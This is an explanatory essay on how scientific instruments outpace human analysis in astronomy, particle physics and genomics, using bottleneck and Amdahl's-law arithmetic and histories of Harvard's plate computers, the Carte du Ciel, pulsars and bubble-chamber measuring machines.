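# Instrument data outgrowing human analysis in astronomy, particle physics and genomics

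## How an instrument's signal becomes a finding

Instruments in astronomy, particle physics and genomics (the study of organisms' complete DNA) often record more data than scientists have time to examine. This was already a problem in the late nineteenth century, when observatories were piling up photographic plates. Since then, scientists have brought in paid assistants, volunteers, specialised software and, most recently, AI systems that can carry out a whole analysis.

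Instruments already produce more data than people can study, but how much faster analysis would help depends on what else has to happen before a signal counts as a finding. It brings more discoveries where good data sit unread, but mostly lengthens the queue where results are waiting for time on a second telescope or for a theory that explains them.

### What the instruments record

A sky survey photographs the same regions repeatedly, recording the positions and brightnesses of objects and how they change. Software subtracts an older image of the region from each new one, and anything left over has appeared, brightened, faded or moved. Each change triggers an automatic alert to astronomers. Each night, the Rubin Observatory in Chile collects about 10 terabytes of images and expects to issue up to seven million alerts. Its camera does not take spectra, which show an object's light spread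 out by wavelength. Astronomers use spectra to work out what an object is made of and how fast it is moving. *The Via Project* (2026), an overview of a spectroscopic survey, argues that nobody can properly classify or explain the explosions Rubin finds without spectra.

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other inside a detector. CMS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, has a magnet that bends the path of every charged particle, and the less a path bends, the higher the particle's momentum. Some layers of the detector mark points along the path, and others stop the particle and measure its energy. The record of one collision, which physicists call an event, is a set of paths, momenta, energies and charges. Many of the particles physicists care about most decay almost at once, so they have to be inferred from this record. According to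 CMS's *Detector*, the experiment takes 40 million snapshots of collisions a second. A system called the trigger selects a small share of them in real time, and the rest are lost for good.

A DNA sequencer produces short strings of letters. Laboratory staff break the DNA into random fragments, the machine reads the fragments, and software finds where each one fits on a reference human genome. Because reading and alignment both sometimes go wrong, laboratories read everything many times. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Big Data* that laboratories collect roughly 100 billion letters to cover the three billion in one genome. The result is a list of variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference. *Rapid genomic sequencing for genetic disease diagnosis and therapy in intensive care* gives a figure of about five million variants per person. The list does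 not show which of them, if any, makes a child ill.

### Five steps

Data in all three fields go through the same steps. First, the instrument records a raw signal. Data reduction turns that signal into calibrated measurements, such as a brightness, a particle track or a string of DNA letters. Classification assigns each measured object or event to a known kind. Interpretation means working out what the classified data show about nature, including causes. Confirmation tests a candidate finding with a new observation or experiment.

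| Step | A supernova | A surplus of top quarks | A childhood disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A survey camera photographs a patch of sky | CMS stores collisions from 2016 to 2018 | Sequencers read the DNA of patients and, where possible, their parents |
| Data reduction | Software subtracts the older image and measures what remains | Software reconstructs paths and energies | Software aligns the fragments and lists the variants |
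| Classification | Programs reject camera artefacts and label the object a likely supernova | Physicists select events that contain a top quark and its antiparticle | Geneticists pick out variants that are new in the child |
| Interpretation | Astronomers work out what kind of star exploded, and how | Physicists ask what produces the surplus | Geneticists tie one gene to the disorder |
| Confirmation | Another telescope takes a spectrum | A second experiment looks for the same surplus | Other groups of patients turn out to have the same variants |

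In practice, the order of the steps is less fixed than in a table. The spectrum that confirms a supernova usually also settles its type, so astronomers tend to interpret the explosion after they confirm it.

The top-quark case shows that physicists can confirm a signal without knowing what causes it. CMS physicists were searching for new kinds of Higgs boson when they found too many pairs of top quarks and antiquarks, right at the minimum energy needed to make a pair. ATLAS, another experiment at the same collider, then measured a surplus of almost the same size, 9.0 picobarns against 8.8 (the unit expresses how often a process happens). CERN's *Elusive romance of top-quark pairs observed at the LHC* leaves no doubt that the effect is real. The favoured explanation is toponium, a fleeting union of the two quarks, but a new particle could produce something similar. A year later CMS had also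 found the surplus in a second type of decay, this time at 5.1 picobarns, and CERN Courier's *Two channels for the top–antitop excess* (2026) reports that physicists still cannot exclude new particles. More collisions from the current run should narrow the options, but neither they nor faster analysis will reveal the detailed structure of the surplus, because the detector's resolution is too coarse.

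In the genetic case, the data had existed for some time. Chen, Dawes and colleagues (2024), in *De novo variants in the RNU4-2 snRNA cause a frequent neurodevelopmental syndrome*, searched the genomes of 8,841 people with undiagnosed developmental disorders and found the same one-letter insertion in 46 of them. None of 33,122 unaffected people in the same collection had it. The gene, RNU4-2, makes no protein, and most searches had concentrated on the 1.5% or so of the genome that does. The team ruled out a sequencing error, found more patients in other collections, bringing the total with variants in the same short region to 115, and used patients' RNA to show that the variants disturb the way cells edit genetic messages. *Mutations in the U4 snRNA gene RNU4-2 cause one of the most prevalent monogenic neurodevelopmental disorders* reports that another group found the same gene by comparing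 41,132 non-coding genes between patients and controls.

### What runs short

The common term "data deluge" covers several different shortages. Stephens and colleagues separated the acquisition, storage, distribution and analysis of data, which is a sensible division for planning a computer centre. But "analysis" then includes everything from processor time to knowing what a gene does, and shortages of these need very different remedies.

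Storage is the simplest shortage to picture. Scientists can buy more of it or keep less. CMS has lately found a middle way, and CMS now records data from every collision, in a much reduced form. Computing runs short when the processors cannot keep up with the recordings. In 2015 Stephens and colleagues calculated that finding the variants in two billion genomes a year, on 100,000 processors, would take methods a thousand to ten thousand times faster than those of the day. (The two billion was the top of their projection for 2025.)

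Even after a computer has finished its work, thousands of candidates may remain for someone to look at. Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*, describe astronomers checking candidates by eye, which becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Machine learning helps most directly with this shortage of human attention. Programs already separate real changes in the sky from image artefacts with better than 99% accuracy.

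Turning a signal into a finding also requires knowing what it means. Before 2024, a geneticist who saw the RNU4-2 insertion in a patient's file would have had no reason to pick it out. Once the importance of this gene and its relatives was clear, researchers could find answers in old files. *Whole-genome discovery of pathogenic snRNA variants and efficient extended-exome screening* describes a reanalysis of 1,578 unsolved cases that gave 19 of them an answer. That is only 1.2%, but spotting the candidates required no new sequencing of those patients.

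Analysis can do less about the shortage of confirming evidence than about any other shortage. About 12% of transients (objects that flare up and fade) have a classification in the international register (*The DESI Transients Survey*, 2026), and such a classification normally rests on a spectrum. The outlook is worse for Rubin's discoveries, only a few percent of which are expected to get spectra (*Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics*, 2026). Two planned space telescopes would help, according to the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), but they could not close the gap by themselves. An AI system can make better use of existing spectra but cannot supply the missing ones. DeBardeleben (2026) makes the general argument in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that no model, however well it reasons, can use a measurement nobody has made.

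### The slowest step and the backlog

Two pieces of arithmetic help to show what a faster step is worth. The first concerns throughput, the number of findings per day. In a chain of necessary steps, output over the long run equals the rate of the slowest one, the bottleneck. Wherever work arrives faster than a step completes it, a backlog builds up:

growth of backlog per day = arrivals per day − completions per day

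Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive each day, astronomers can classify 100, and telescopes can confirm 5. For simplicity, assume every candidate is worth testing. The backlog of unclassified candidates grows by 900 a day, and the backlog of classified but unconfirmed ones grows by 95. If classification became a hundred times faster, all 1,000 new candidates could be classified each day and the first backlog would stop growing. But telescopes could still confirm only 5 a day, so the second backlog would grow by 995 a day instead of 95.

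After a year without the faster classifier, some 363,000 candidates are waiting for confirmation, most of them unclassified. If the classifier had been in use from the start, all of them would be labelled, which is useful, but just as many would still need confirmation. DeBardeleben imagines a similar funnel in materials research, where AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations cut them to 40, managers choose six to make, and only two fit the instrument's schedule. A tenfold increase in proposals would not change that schedule.

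### Amdahl's law

Speed is how long one project takes from start to finish. A laboratory that runs ten projects at once instead of one has ten times the throughput but finishes none of them sooner. For this reason, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) recommends that researchers report speed and throughput separately and include the effort of validation in both.

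The rule for speed comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs went on housekeeping that had to run in sequence. Even if engineers cut that share by half or a little more, he reasoned, it would hold the whole machine to five to seven times its original speed. His paper contained no equation. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern wording, which in symbols is

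S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the step being improved, s is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

If a ten-month project includes six months of analysis, and that analysis becomes 100 times faster, then p is 0.6, s is 100, and S is 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.46. Even instant analysis would raise S only to 1/(1 − p), or 2.5. The six months shrink to about two days, so the other four months now make up nearly the whole project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts the same pattern in the company's own work, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

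*A 26-hour system of highly sensitive whole genome sequencing for emergency management* breaks down the timing of an earlier 50-hour method for diagnosing critically ill babies by genome sequencing, in which computer analysis took 17.25 hours. Making that analysis instantaneous would have sped up diagnosis by a factor of about 1.5. *An automated 13.5 hour system for scalable diagnosis and acute management guidance* (Owen, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2022) reports a total of about 13 hours and 20 minutes. The sequencing machine ran for more than 11 of those hours, while alignment and variant calling took 34 minutes, so eliminating those two steps would save about 4%. Owen and colleagues also found that quick diagnosis had exposed a different bottleneck, because doctors had an answer within a day but often did not know how to treat the disease.

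The formula is much less reliable when applied to science as a whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up and 10% is insight that has to come in sequence, which caps the gain at tenfold. The arithmetic is right, but the cap is very sensitive to the assumed 90%. It would be fivefold at 80% and twentyfold at 95%.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

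Steps often overlap, but Amdahl's formula adds their times as if each began when the last one ended. *Accelerated identification of disease-causing variants with ultra-rapid nanopore genome sequencing* describes a system in which computers translate the signal into letters and align them while the sequencer is still running. The team had a candidate variant in under eight hours. Analysis that keeps pace with the instrument adds almost nothing to the total time, so speeding it up further would save almost nothing, and counting its hours in p would overstate the benefit.

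Better classification can also improve the choice of objects to confirm, which is probably the most important exception to the slowest-step rule. Suppose the 5 confirmed findings a day come from 10 spectra, and the other 5 spectra are of uninteresting objects. If nine in ten of the objects a classifier selected were worthwhile, the same telescope time would give 9 findings, though 10 spectra can never confirm more than 10 objects. Rehemtulla and colleagues call this share of worthwhile targets purity, and want astronomers to give it priority because telescope time is scarce. For some questions, though, astronomers don't need a spectrum of each object. Rehemtulla and colleagues judge that samples of supernovae sorted by programs using only brightness and colour are already pure enough for very sensitive studies of the universe as a whole.

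When a step in the analysis becomes faster, people use it more. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs where Amdahl's formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. The speed-ups were larger because researchers with a faster machine ran finer and larger simulations in the same time, which mainly increased the parallel part of the work.

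If the researchers on the ten-month project keep to ten months and still spend six on analysis, they complete analysis that would once have taken 600 months, and the project contains about 60 times as much work as before. Whether it is worth 60 times as much depends on what the researchers find in the extra analysis. Sometimes extra analysis leads to a major finding. Physicists found the top-quark surplus, which they had long thought too subtle to measure at the Large Hadron Collider, by applying better techniques to collisions recorded years earlier, though they still needed ATLAS to check it.

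## Photographic plates and chart paper read by hand, 1880s to 1960s

A nineteenth-century astronomer at the eyepiece observed and measured a star in one sitting, so little was left to examine later. Photography separated observation from measurement. Ernest Mouchez, director of the Paris Observatory, calculated in an 1885 letter that about 6,000 one-hour exposures would cover the whole sky and capture 20 or 25 million stars (quoted in Chinnici 2022, *Precursors to IAU*). That is three or four thousand stars for each hour at the telescope, and someone still had to find each one on the plate and measure it.

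### Harvard's plates and computers

Harvard College Observatory built the world's largest collection of astronomical photographic plates. Williams (2025), in *DASCH*, puts the total at about 550,000, dating from the 1880s to August 1992. Anna Palmer Draper, widow of the astronomer Henry Draper, began paying for the work in his memory. Over the years, the observatory employed dozens of women to look after and analyse the plates. Astronomers called these women computers because they did the calculations.

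One of them, Annie Jump Cannon, sorted the stars for the Henry Draper Catalogue. A prism in the telescope spread each star's light into a small streak crossed by dark lines, and Cannon classified the star by the pattern of those lines. David Darling's online encyclopedia says that the catalogue lists 225,300 stars and that Cannon classified every one herself. According to the biographical archive MacTutor, she did this between 1911 and 1915 and could classify more than three stars a minute. The National Women's History Museum's *Annie Jump Cannon* gives her rate as 5,000 a month, which fits the size of the catalogue.

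At three stars a minute, though, 5,000 stars take only 28 hours, and the whole catalogue takes about 1,250 hours, or seven months of full-time work. The rest of those four years presumably went on handling plates, identifying stars and writing down results. Checking the results and preparing them for print then took until 1924. A machine that classified spectra instantly would have saved Cannon about seven months on a thirteen-year project.

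Cannon had arranged the classes in a smooth order from blue-white stars to red ones, but astronomers did not realise that this was an order of temperature until physicists had worked out how heat strips electrons from atoms. In 1925 Cecilia Payne, also at Harvard, used the physicists' theory to turn the classes into temperatures.

Henrietta Leavitt made her discovery while doing equally routine work, comparing plates of the same region from different nights to find variable stars, which brighten and fade. In 1908 she published a list of 1,777 in the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. She had worked out the period (the time a star takes to go through one cycle) for 16 of them, and noted that the brighter ones had longer periods. By 1912 she had the periods of 25 stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud. When she plotted their brightness against the logarithm of the period, the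 stars fell close to a straight line.

All the stars in the Cloud are at roughly the same distance from Earth, so those that looked brighter really were brighter. This made the relation a way of measuring distance. Once astronomers had calibrated it on a few stars at known distances, they could time any star of this type, read off its true brightness M and compare that with its apparent brightness m. The distance in parsecs (one parsec is about 3.3 light years) is then

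d = 10^((m − M + 5)/5)

where M and m are in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers mean fainter stars. No single plate could have shown Leavitt the relation. She needed many plates of the same stars, and the patience to measure them all.

Most of the measurements the collection could yield were not made until a machine scanned the plates. Harvard's custom-built scanner first ran in July 2005 and finished on 28 March 2024. A burst water main, the pandemic and a disk failure stopped it for about three and a half years in all. The project covered 429,274 plates and produced 23.6 billion brightness measurements of some 252 million objects. It left out the plates of spectra, the kind Cannon had read.

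The historian Owen Gingerich told the magazine Astronomy that he didn't think anybody had ever made a list of what astronomers have found in the plates. Astronomers now value the plates mainly because they cover a century, long enough to show slow changes in stars and rare outbursts near black holes. Such changes are hard to confirm. In 2016 Bradley Schaefer used the digitised plates to argue that KIC 8462852, a star already famous for its irregular dips in brightness, had faded by about 14% over a century. Michael Hippke and colleagues then found similar drifts in ordinary stars and attributed them to the data. Williams warns of false long-term trends in one version of the Harvard measurements, because the photographic emulsions changed over the years. More careful analysis can reduce that problem, but astronomers cannot repeat the original observations.

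### The Carte du Ciel

Mouchez wanted to map the entire sky, which was plainly too much work for one observatory. In 1887 he brought 55 participants from about a dozen countries to Paris to plan the Carte du Ciel ("map of the sky"). David Gill, who ran the observatory at the Cape of Good Hope, persuaded them to produce both a chart and a catalogue. The Chart would be a printed picture of the sky down to magnitude 14, made from 40-minute exposures. The Astrographic Catalogue would list exact positions for the stars down to magnitude 11, using five-minute exposures.

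By 1891 the organisers had divided the sky into 18 horizontal bands, from Greenwich's around the north celestial pole to Melbourne's around the south, and assigned each to a different observatory. Each observatory was to take more than a thousand plates for the Chart and the same number for the Catalogue. The organisers expected the photography to take about six years, assuming a hundred usable nights a year.

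Measuring the plates took far longer. Each plate carried a grid of five-millimetre squares, and a worker used a special microscope to read each star's position within the grid. Others converted these readings into positions on the sky and adjusted them to the year 1900. Gill recommended women for the measuring because they cost less. Dorothea Klumpke ran the bureau in Paris, and four nuns did the work at the Vatican. IMCCE (2013), the French institute for celestial mechanics, reports 20 to 30 women at each observatory and 22,652 plates measured by hand.

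The last volume of the Catalogue appeared in 1964. The network of observatories had taken 73 years from the division of the sky to publish about 4.6 million positions, an average of about 63,000 a year. Cannon alone had classified about 60,000 stars a year, although judging a spectrum by eye is quicker than measuring a position.

The Catalogue had other problems besides slow measuring. La Plata's lens broke and Rio de Janeiro never mounted its telescope, so other observatories had to take over their bands of sky. When the First World War interrupted the work, only Oxford had almost finished its share. Chinnici's summary of the costs gives 12 million francs for publication, twice the 6 million for photographs and measurements.

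Printing costs hurt the Chart most, because the organisers wanted its plates engraved on copper. *The sky charts*, from the Italian astrophysics institute INAF, adds that some regions were never photographed for it. Eight of the 18 bands never had a chart printed. Gill had predicted in 1889 that the Chart would "become effete long before the work is finished", and astronomers' interests did move on. From the 1920s they were learning about the structure of the universe from objects much fainter than the Chart could show, and newer telescopes could photograph nine times as much sky on one plate (the Palomar plates in California are the best-known result). The International Astronomical Union gave up the Chart in 1970.

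Edward Pickering, director of the Harvard College Observatory, had stayed out of the project. He used a lens with a much wider field, accepted less exact positions, and in 1903 published a map of the whole sky on 55 plates.

Chinnici thinks the Carte du Ciel also drew money and people away from astrophysics in the countries that took part, which helped the United States pull ahead. The Catalogue did prove useful, but mostly decades later, for measuring how fast stars move across the sky. Accurate positions from around 1900 are more useful for this than new ones. In the 1990s the US Naval Observatory digitised the Catalogue, and astronomers compared its positions with those from the Hipparcos satellite to calculate the stars' motions.

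### The discovery of pulsars

In the 1960s, radio astronomers still read many of their results by eye from ink traces on moving paper. In July 1967 a new radio telescope near Cambridge began to survey the sky with 2,048 aerials spread over 4.5 acres. Antony Hewish had designed it to find quasars, the very bright and compact centres of distant galaxies. Their radio signals flicker as they pass through gas streaming from the Sun, much as stars twinkle. The receivers responded within a tenth of a second, fast enough to record this flicker, which few earlier radio telescopes could do.

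Hewish's graduate student Jocelyn Bell helped build the telescope, ran it and analysed all the charts. Its four recorders produced 96 feet (29 metres) of paper a day (Bell Burnell 1979, *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*) and 5.8 kilometres in six months (Bell Burnell 2009, *Reflections on the Discovery of Pulsars*).

After a few hundred feet of chart paper, Bell could recognise both quasars and interference. In August she noticed a bit of "scruff" that looked like neither, and remembered seeing it before, from the same part of the sky. It also came in the middle of the night, when the telescope pointed away from the Sun and quasars should hardly flicker. It was easy to miss. Bell Burnell estimates in *Reflections on the discovery of pulsars and lessons for today* that it took up half a centimetre of the 120 metres of paper from one scan of the sky, and appeared in only about one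 scan in five.

Hewish at first suspected interference because the source seemed to shift its position slightly, which a star would not do (Hewish 1974, *Pulsars and High Density Physics*). The shifts later proved to be an effect of the source's changing strength. To see the signal in detail, Bell had to run the paper faster as the source passed overhead. For weeks she recorded only noise. Then, around 28 November, the pen drew a row of pulses about 1⅓ seconds apart. The group spent the next month looking for a mundane explanation.

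| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interference from Earth | Compare the times at which the signal appeared on earlier charts | It kept time with the stars, which rise four minutes earlier each day |
| A fault in the equipment | Observe with a second telescope and separate receivers | The second telescope picked up the same pulses |
| A source within the solar system | Measure the delay between high and low frequencies, which grows as a signal crosses thin gas in space | The delay implied a distance of about 200 light years |
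| A transmitter on another planet | Time the pulses for several weeks, looking for the planet's orbit | The only motion was the Earth's own |

Shortly before Christmas, during routine chart reading, Bell spotted similar scruff in a different part of the sky. She went to the telescope that night and recorded pulses 1.2 seconds apart. Two more sources followed in January. Finding several sources made it very unlikely that the signals were artificial. The group's paper appeared in *Nature* on 24 February 1968. Hewish suggested that the sources might be vibrating neutron stars, the tiny, extremely dense remains of exploded stars. Thomas Gold offered a better explanation, that they were spinning neutron stars. He predicted that they would gradually slow down, and observers soon confirmed this for the pulsar in the Crab Nebula.

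All this checking had a price. While Bell was making special observations of the pulsars, the ordinary charts piled up unread.

### Would a filter have removed the signal?

Bell Burnell has asked more than once whether a computer search would have found pulsars. In her 1979 account, she says the group chose not to use a computer at first because they did not yet know how the telescope behaved and it was difficult to program a computer to recognise different kinds of signal. In her 2009 account, she says that no computing facilities were available.

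The electronics applied one filter, removing the steady part of each signal and plotting the fluctuations separately (Longair 2022, *Radio Astronomy and the rise of high energy astrophysics*). This helped with detecting the pulsar, because its strongly fluctuating signal passed through the filter.

A program that picked out quasars automatically would probably have discarded Bell's signal. Under Hewish's rule, a real source, unlike interference from a passing tractor or motorcycle, should appear at the same position in repeated scans. Bell's source was missing from four scans out of five and seemed to move. If its appearances were independent, it would have shown up in both scans of a given successive pair only 4% of the time. A programmer might also have excluded the night-time part of the sky, where theory predicted little flicker. A program that looked for regular pulses could have detected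 the source, given fast enough recordings, but nobody had a reason to write one before 1967.

The charts would still have existed, and a mistaken filter does much less harm if it only labels data instead of deleting them. After finding the first four pulsars, Bell searched several miles of old charts for others, though she found only faint candidates.

People reading charts by eye also missed pulsars. In the mid-1960s an observer on another survey saw a recorder pen sweep rhythmically across the paper, thumped the machine, and went home when the sweeping stopped. He had made the first observation of the pulsar now called PSR 0329+54 but did not log it. Bell Burnell credits her discovery of pulsars partly to knowing her equipment and having time to follow up oddities, and partly to knowing too little astrophysics to dismiss the signal as artificial. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical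 Survey Data* (2016) adds that she examined all the data by eye, as did the physicists who found muon-catalysed fusion by chance in bubble-chamber film.

No one could do that with a modern survey. According to *Astroinformatics Challenges from Next-generation Radio Continuum Surveys* (2016), a present-day Bell would be unlikely to succeed with ASKAP, a radio telescope in Australia, because she would face petabytes of data from a machine that nobody fully understands. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) starts with the same example, then discusses software that picks out unusual sources without a description of what to look for. Such software still needs a rule for handling signals that, like Bell's, are absent most of the time.

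## Bubble-chamber film and the first automatic measuring, 1952 to 1970

Several years before Jocelyn Bell examined every foot of her chart paper herself, particle physicists gave up doing the same with their own data, because a detector called the bubble chamber was producing millions of photographs.

### A hundred times more events

Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber at the University of Michigan in 1952. Operators of a bubble chamber keep a liquid under pressure, slightly hotter than its normal boiling point, and suddenly release the pressure. For a moment the liquid is hot enough to boil but has not begun to, and any charged particle that crosses it leaves a trail of tiny bubbles. Cameras photograph the trail from several angles, and the operators restore the pressure before the next burst of particles.

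Physicists had previously photographed many particle tracks in cloud chambers, where droplets form along a particle's path through a gas. The liquid in a bubble chamber has far more atomic nuclei in the same volume, so a particle is much more likely to hit one. According to the introduction to Hough's *A Computer Learns To See* (1962), a lecture given at Brookhaven National Laboratory, bubble chambers produced about a hundred times as many interesting events. Cloud chambers had produced a few a day, and physicists could keep up with them using a projector, some geometry and a slide rule.

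Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, heard about the bubble chamber from Glaser over lunch at a conference in April 1953. In his Nobel lecture, *Recent Developments in Particle Physics*, Alvarez (1969) recalls that he wanted a better way to study strange particles, which are unstable but last far longer than physicists had expected. In two years, a group at Brookhaven had photographed only a few of the reactions that interested him. Raising the pressure in a cloud chamber would not have helped, because the recovery time between photographs would have increased at least in proportion. Alvarez's 10-inch bubble chamber could take a photograph every six seconds, as fast as Berkeley's accelerator delivered bursts of particles.

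Alvarez's group filled its chambers with liquid hydrogen because its nuclei are mostly single protons, which keeps the collisions simple. The first chamber to show tracks, in February 1954, was 1.5 inches across. When Alvarez asked for $2.5 million to build a 72-inch chamber, his largest working chamber measured four inches. His 1955 proposal also called for semi-automatic measuring machines and for computers to reconstruct the tracks. No one had yet used either for this work. The 72-inch chamber first ran on 24 March 1959.

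### From photograph to particle

Each time the 72-inch chamber fired, it produced three photographs from different angles, known as a triad. Technicians called scanners projected the film onto a table and looked for the kinds of event the experiment had specified. They wrote down each event's roll and frame number, and clerks copied these onto punched cards for a master list. *Human Computers as Instruments* counts scanners, along with women such as Harvard's human computers, among the workers who made discoveries as well as processing data.

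*Analysis of Bubble Chamber Data* (Humphrey and Rosenfeld, 1963) describes how the Berkeley group then measured the tracks. The operator put the film on a machine called a Franckenstein, after its co-designer Jack Franck, and moved it until a track lay under a cross hair. An electronic control kept the track centred as the film moved, while the machine recorded the track's position every few millimetres. The operator repeated this for every track in all three views. Measuring one event took about ten minutes.

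The measurements had to be extremely precise. As in CMS today, a magnet bent the particles' paths, and the amount of bending gave the momentum:

p = 0.3 × B × R

Here p is the momentum in GeV/c (the usual unit in particle physics), B is the magnetic field in teslas, and R is the radius of the curve in metres. In a field of 1.5 teslas, a particle with a momentum of 1 GeV/c follows a curve of about 2.2 metres radius. Over half a metre, that track departs from a straight line by 14 millimetres. Images on the film were a fifteenth of life size, so the departure there was a little under one millimetre. To know the momentum to 1%, the operator had to measure it to about nine thousandths of a millimetre. At ten times the momentum, the measurement had to be ten times as precise.

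A program called PANG then worked out where each track had been inside the chamber. A bubble's image in one photograph gives a line of sight, and the lines of sight from two photographs cross at the bubble. The program had to correct for distortion in the lenses, shrinkage of the film and the bending of light in the window and the liquid. The operator had usually not measured exactly the same bubbles in both views, so PANG interpolated between neighbouring points to find ones that matched. Finally, it fitted a curve to the points and calculated the particle's momentum and direction at each end.

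Energy and momentum are the same before and after a collision, but because of measurement errors the figures for the separate tracks never quite added up. Another program, KICK, adjusted them until they did, changing them as little as possible. More exactly, it minimised

χ² = Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where mᵢ is a measured value, such as the momentum of one track, xᵢ is the adjusted value, and σᵢ is the estimated error of the measurement. Dividing by the error means that KICK could shift a poor measurement a long way but a good one only slightly.

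This fit also helped to identify the particles. A particle's energy depends on its mass as well as its momentum, so the fit required assuming which particle had made each track. Two tracks forming a V, for example, might come from a neutral lambda particle, which decays into a proton and a pion, or from a neutral K meson, which decays into two pions. KICK tried each possibility in turn, and a wrong one usually gave a large χ². Some events fitted more than one possibility, and a physicist had to choose between them.

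Before KICK, physicists had made the adjustments by hand, moving points around on a chart. Alvarez says that an experienced physicist could solve only a few of these problems in a day. KICK took about a second for each point where particles collided or decayed. While the group was writing the core of the program, a respected visitor saw the pile of unanalysed results and complained of a "foolish deployment of our forces". The visitor argued that if the programmers worked on the charts instead, they would have some important physics in a month or two. The visitor may have been right, but the group was soon measuring 100,000 events a year, which would have kept 100 physicists busy full time at four events a day each.

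### The bottleneck moves

In the year to June 1962, Berkeley's 72-inch chamber produced a million triads. About 100 people, including physicists and technicians, recorded some 200,000 interesting events from the film, and measured and processed about 100,000 of them. Physicists chose which kinds of event to measure, so the rest were not all a backlog.

Humphrey and Rosenfeld put the time to scan a triad at about a minute. At that rate, scanning all the film once would take roughly 16,700 hours, and measuring 100,000 events at ten minutes each would take the same. The actual work was greater, because the group usually scanned its film at least twice and only about half of the measurements ended up in published results. Some of the others had failed and needed repeating, and some turned out to be of events that nobody wanted.

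The slowest step depended on the experiment. Hough explains that a typical experiment needed about 100,000 exposures to find a few tens or hundreds of strange-particle events. Scanning was the bottleneck for the rarest events. But physicists quickly learned to produce a new particle more efficiently, and then they had so many good events that measuring became the bottleneck. Once they had several thousand events of one type, keeping records and following up doubtful cases could also become an enormous job.

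At Berkeley, paper records were impractical beyond a few hundred events, so the group used a program called LINGO to keep a catalogue on magnetic tape, which could hold the status of 100,000 events. Processing each event once should have taken about 12 seconds of computer time, but one typical experiment used about a minute per new event, partly because the programs kept rereading the 50,000 events already on tape. Humphrey and Rosenfeld add that computer use rose sharply with the number of physicists on an experiment, particularly if some of them were impatient.

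Faster measuring was expected to worsen the data-handling problem. Even in condensed form, the results from a million events would fill 157 reels of tape, and a computer would need about ten hours just to read them.

### Faster measuring machines

The first Franckenstein was working reliably in 1957. By early 1963 the Berkeley group had four for film from the 72-inch bubble chamber and ran each of them 120 hours a week, enough to measure about 140,000 events a year. To measure a million a year, the group would have needed about 30 machines and 99 people. Several laboratories therefore looked for ways to automate more of the operator's work.

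| Machine | What the operator did | What the machine and its computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Franckenstein | Lined up each track with a cross hair | Followed the track and recorded its position |
| Scanning and Measuring Projector | Moved a small window roughly along each track | Recorded the points inside the window, removed stray ones and asked for a repeat if something was wrong |
| Flying-spot digitizer | Marked a few rough points on each interesting track | Measured every bubble in the photograph and kept those near the marked points |
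| Spiral Reader | Centred the point where the tracks met | Recorded all the tracks leading away from that point |

Paul Hough and Brian Powell developed the flying-spot digitizer, also known as the Hough-Powell device, at CERN. They worked on measuring because automatic scanning looked much harder, but they wanted a machine that could later do both. Existing machines needed an operator to lead them along each track. Hough and Powell decided to have their machine measure everything first, then use the operator's guidance to choose what to keep.

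Their machine had a disc with narrow slits, spinning 60 times a second in front of a fixed slit. Light shining through both made a spot about 15 thousandths of a millimetre wide, which swept across the film line by line. The light dimmed by 25 to 50% when the spot crossed the image of a bubble. Part of the beam fell on a fine grating, and the machine counted grating lines to locate the spot to within about two thousandths of a millimetre.

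Because the machine recorded so many bubbles, the computer could average the positions of 20 or 30 neighbouring ones. This reduced the error to well under a thousandth of a millimetre, nearly ten times smaller than with conventional machines. The machine could also measure how densely the bubbles lay along a track, which gives the particle's speed. Speed and momentum together often give the particle's mass. Physicists had often ignored bubble density because measuring it by hand took so much work.

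The Spiral Reader took longest to develop. Bruce McCormick proposed the idea in 1956, and the first two versions failed. It became practical only when small, cheap computers were available to control it. A slit moved outwards in a spiral from the centre of the event, and the machine recorded the angle and distance whenever a track crossed it. Alvarez reports that this machine and a near-identical one measured 1.25 million events in one year. By the end of 1968 the group was measuring 1.5 million events a year, about 15 times its output in 1961–62, with only a modest increase in staff.

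### Finding a line by counting votes

To scan film without an operator, a computer would have to find the tracks itself. The flying-spot digitizer gave it a list of tens of thousands of points for each photograph, with nothing to show which points belonged to the same track.

Hough describes an early program by George Rabinowitz that joined points into pieces of track if they lay close enough together. It took about five seconds per photograph, and Hough called the result "very imperfect scanning". The program did not try to work out whether several tracks started at the same place, which a scanner needs to know to recognise an event.

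Hough had also invented a different method, now called the Hough transform, which he patented in 1962. It turns the search for a line into a count of votes. Any straight line that isn't vertical has the equation y = mx + b, where m is its slope and b is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Normally m and b are fixed, and x and y change as you move along the line. Hough did the opposite. He took one point, with a known x and y, and asked which lines could pass through it. The answer is every line for which

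b = y − mx

For each slope, a point counts as a vote for one value of the intercept b. A film might show bubbles at (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), plus a stray one at (2, 1).

| Bubble | b if m = 1 | b if m = 2 | b if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 7) | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| (2, 1), stray | −1 | −3 | −5 |

The combination m = 2 and b = 1 fits three bubbles, and no other combination in the table fits more than one, so the computer has found the line y = 2x + 1. With real film, it divides the possible slopes and heights into a grid of boxes, counts the bubbles that fit each box and looks for the highest counts.

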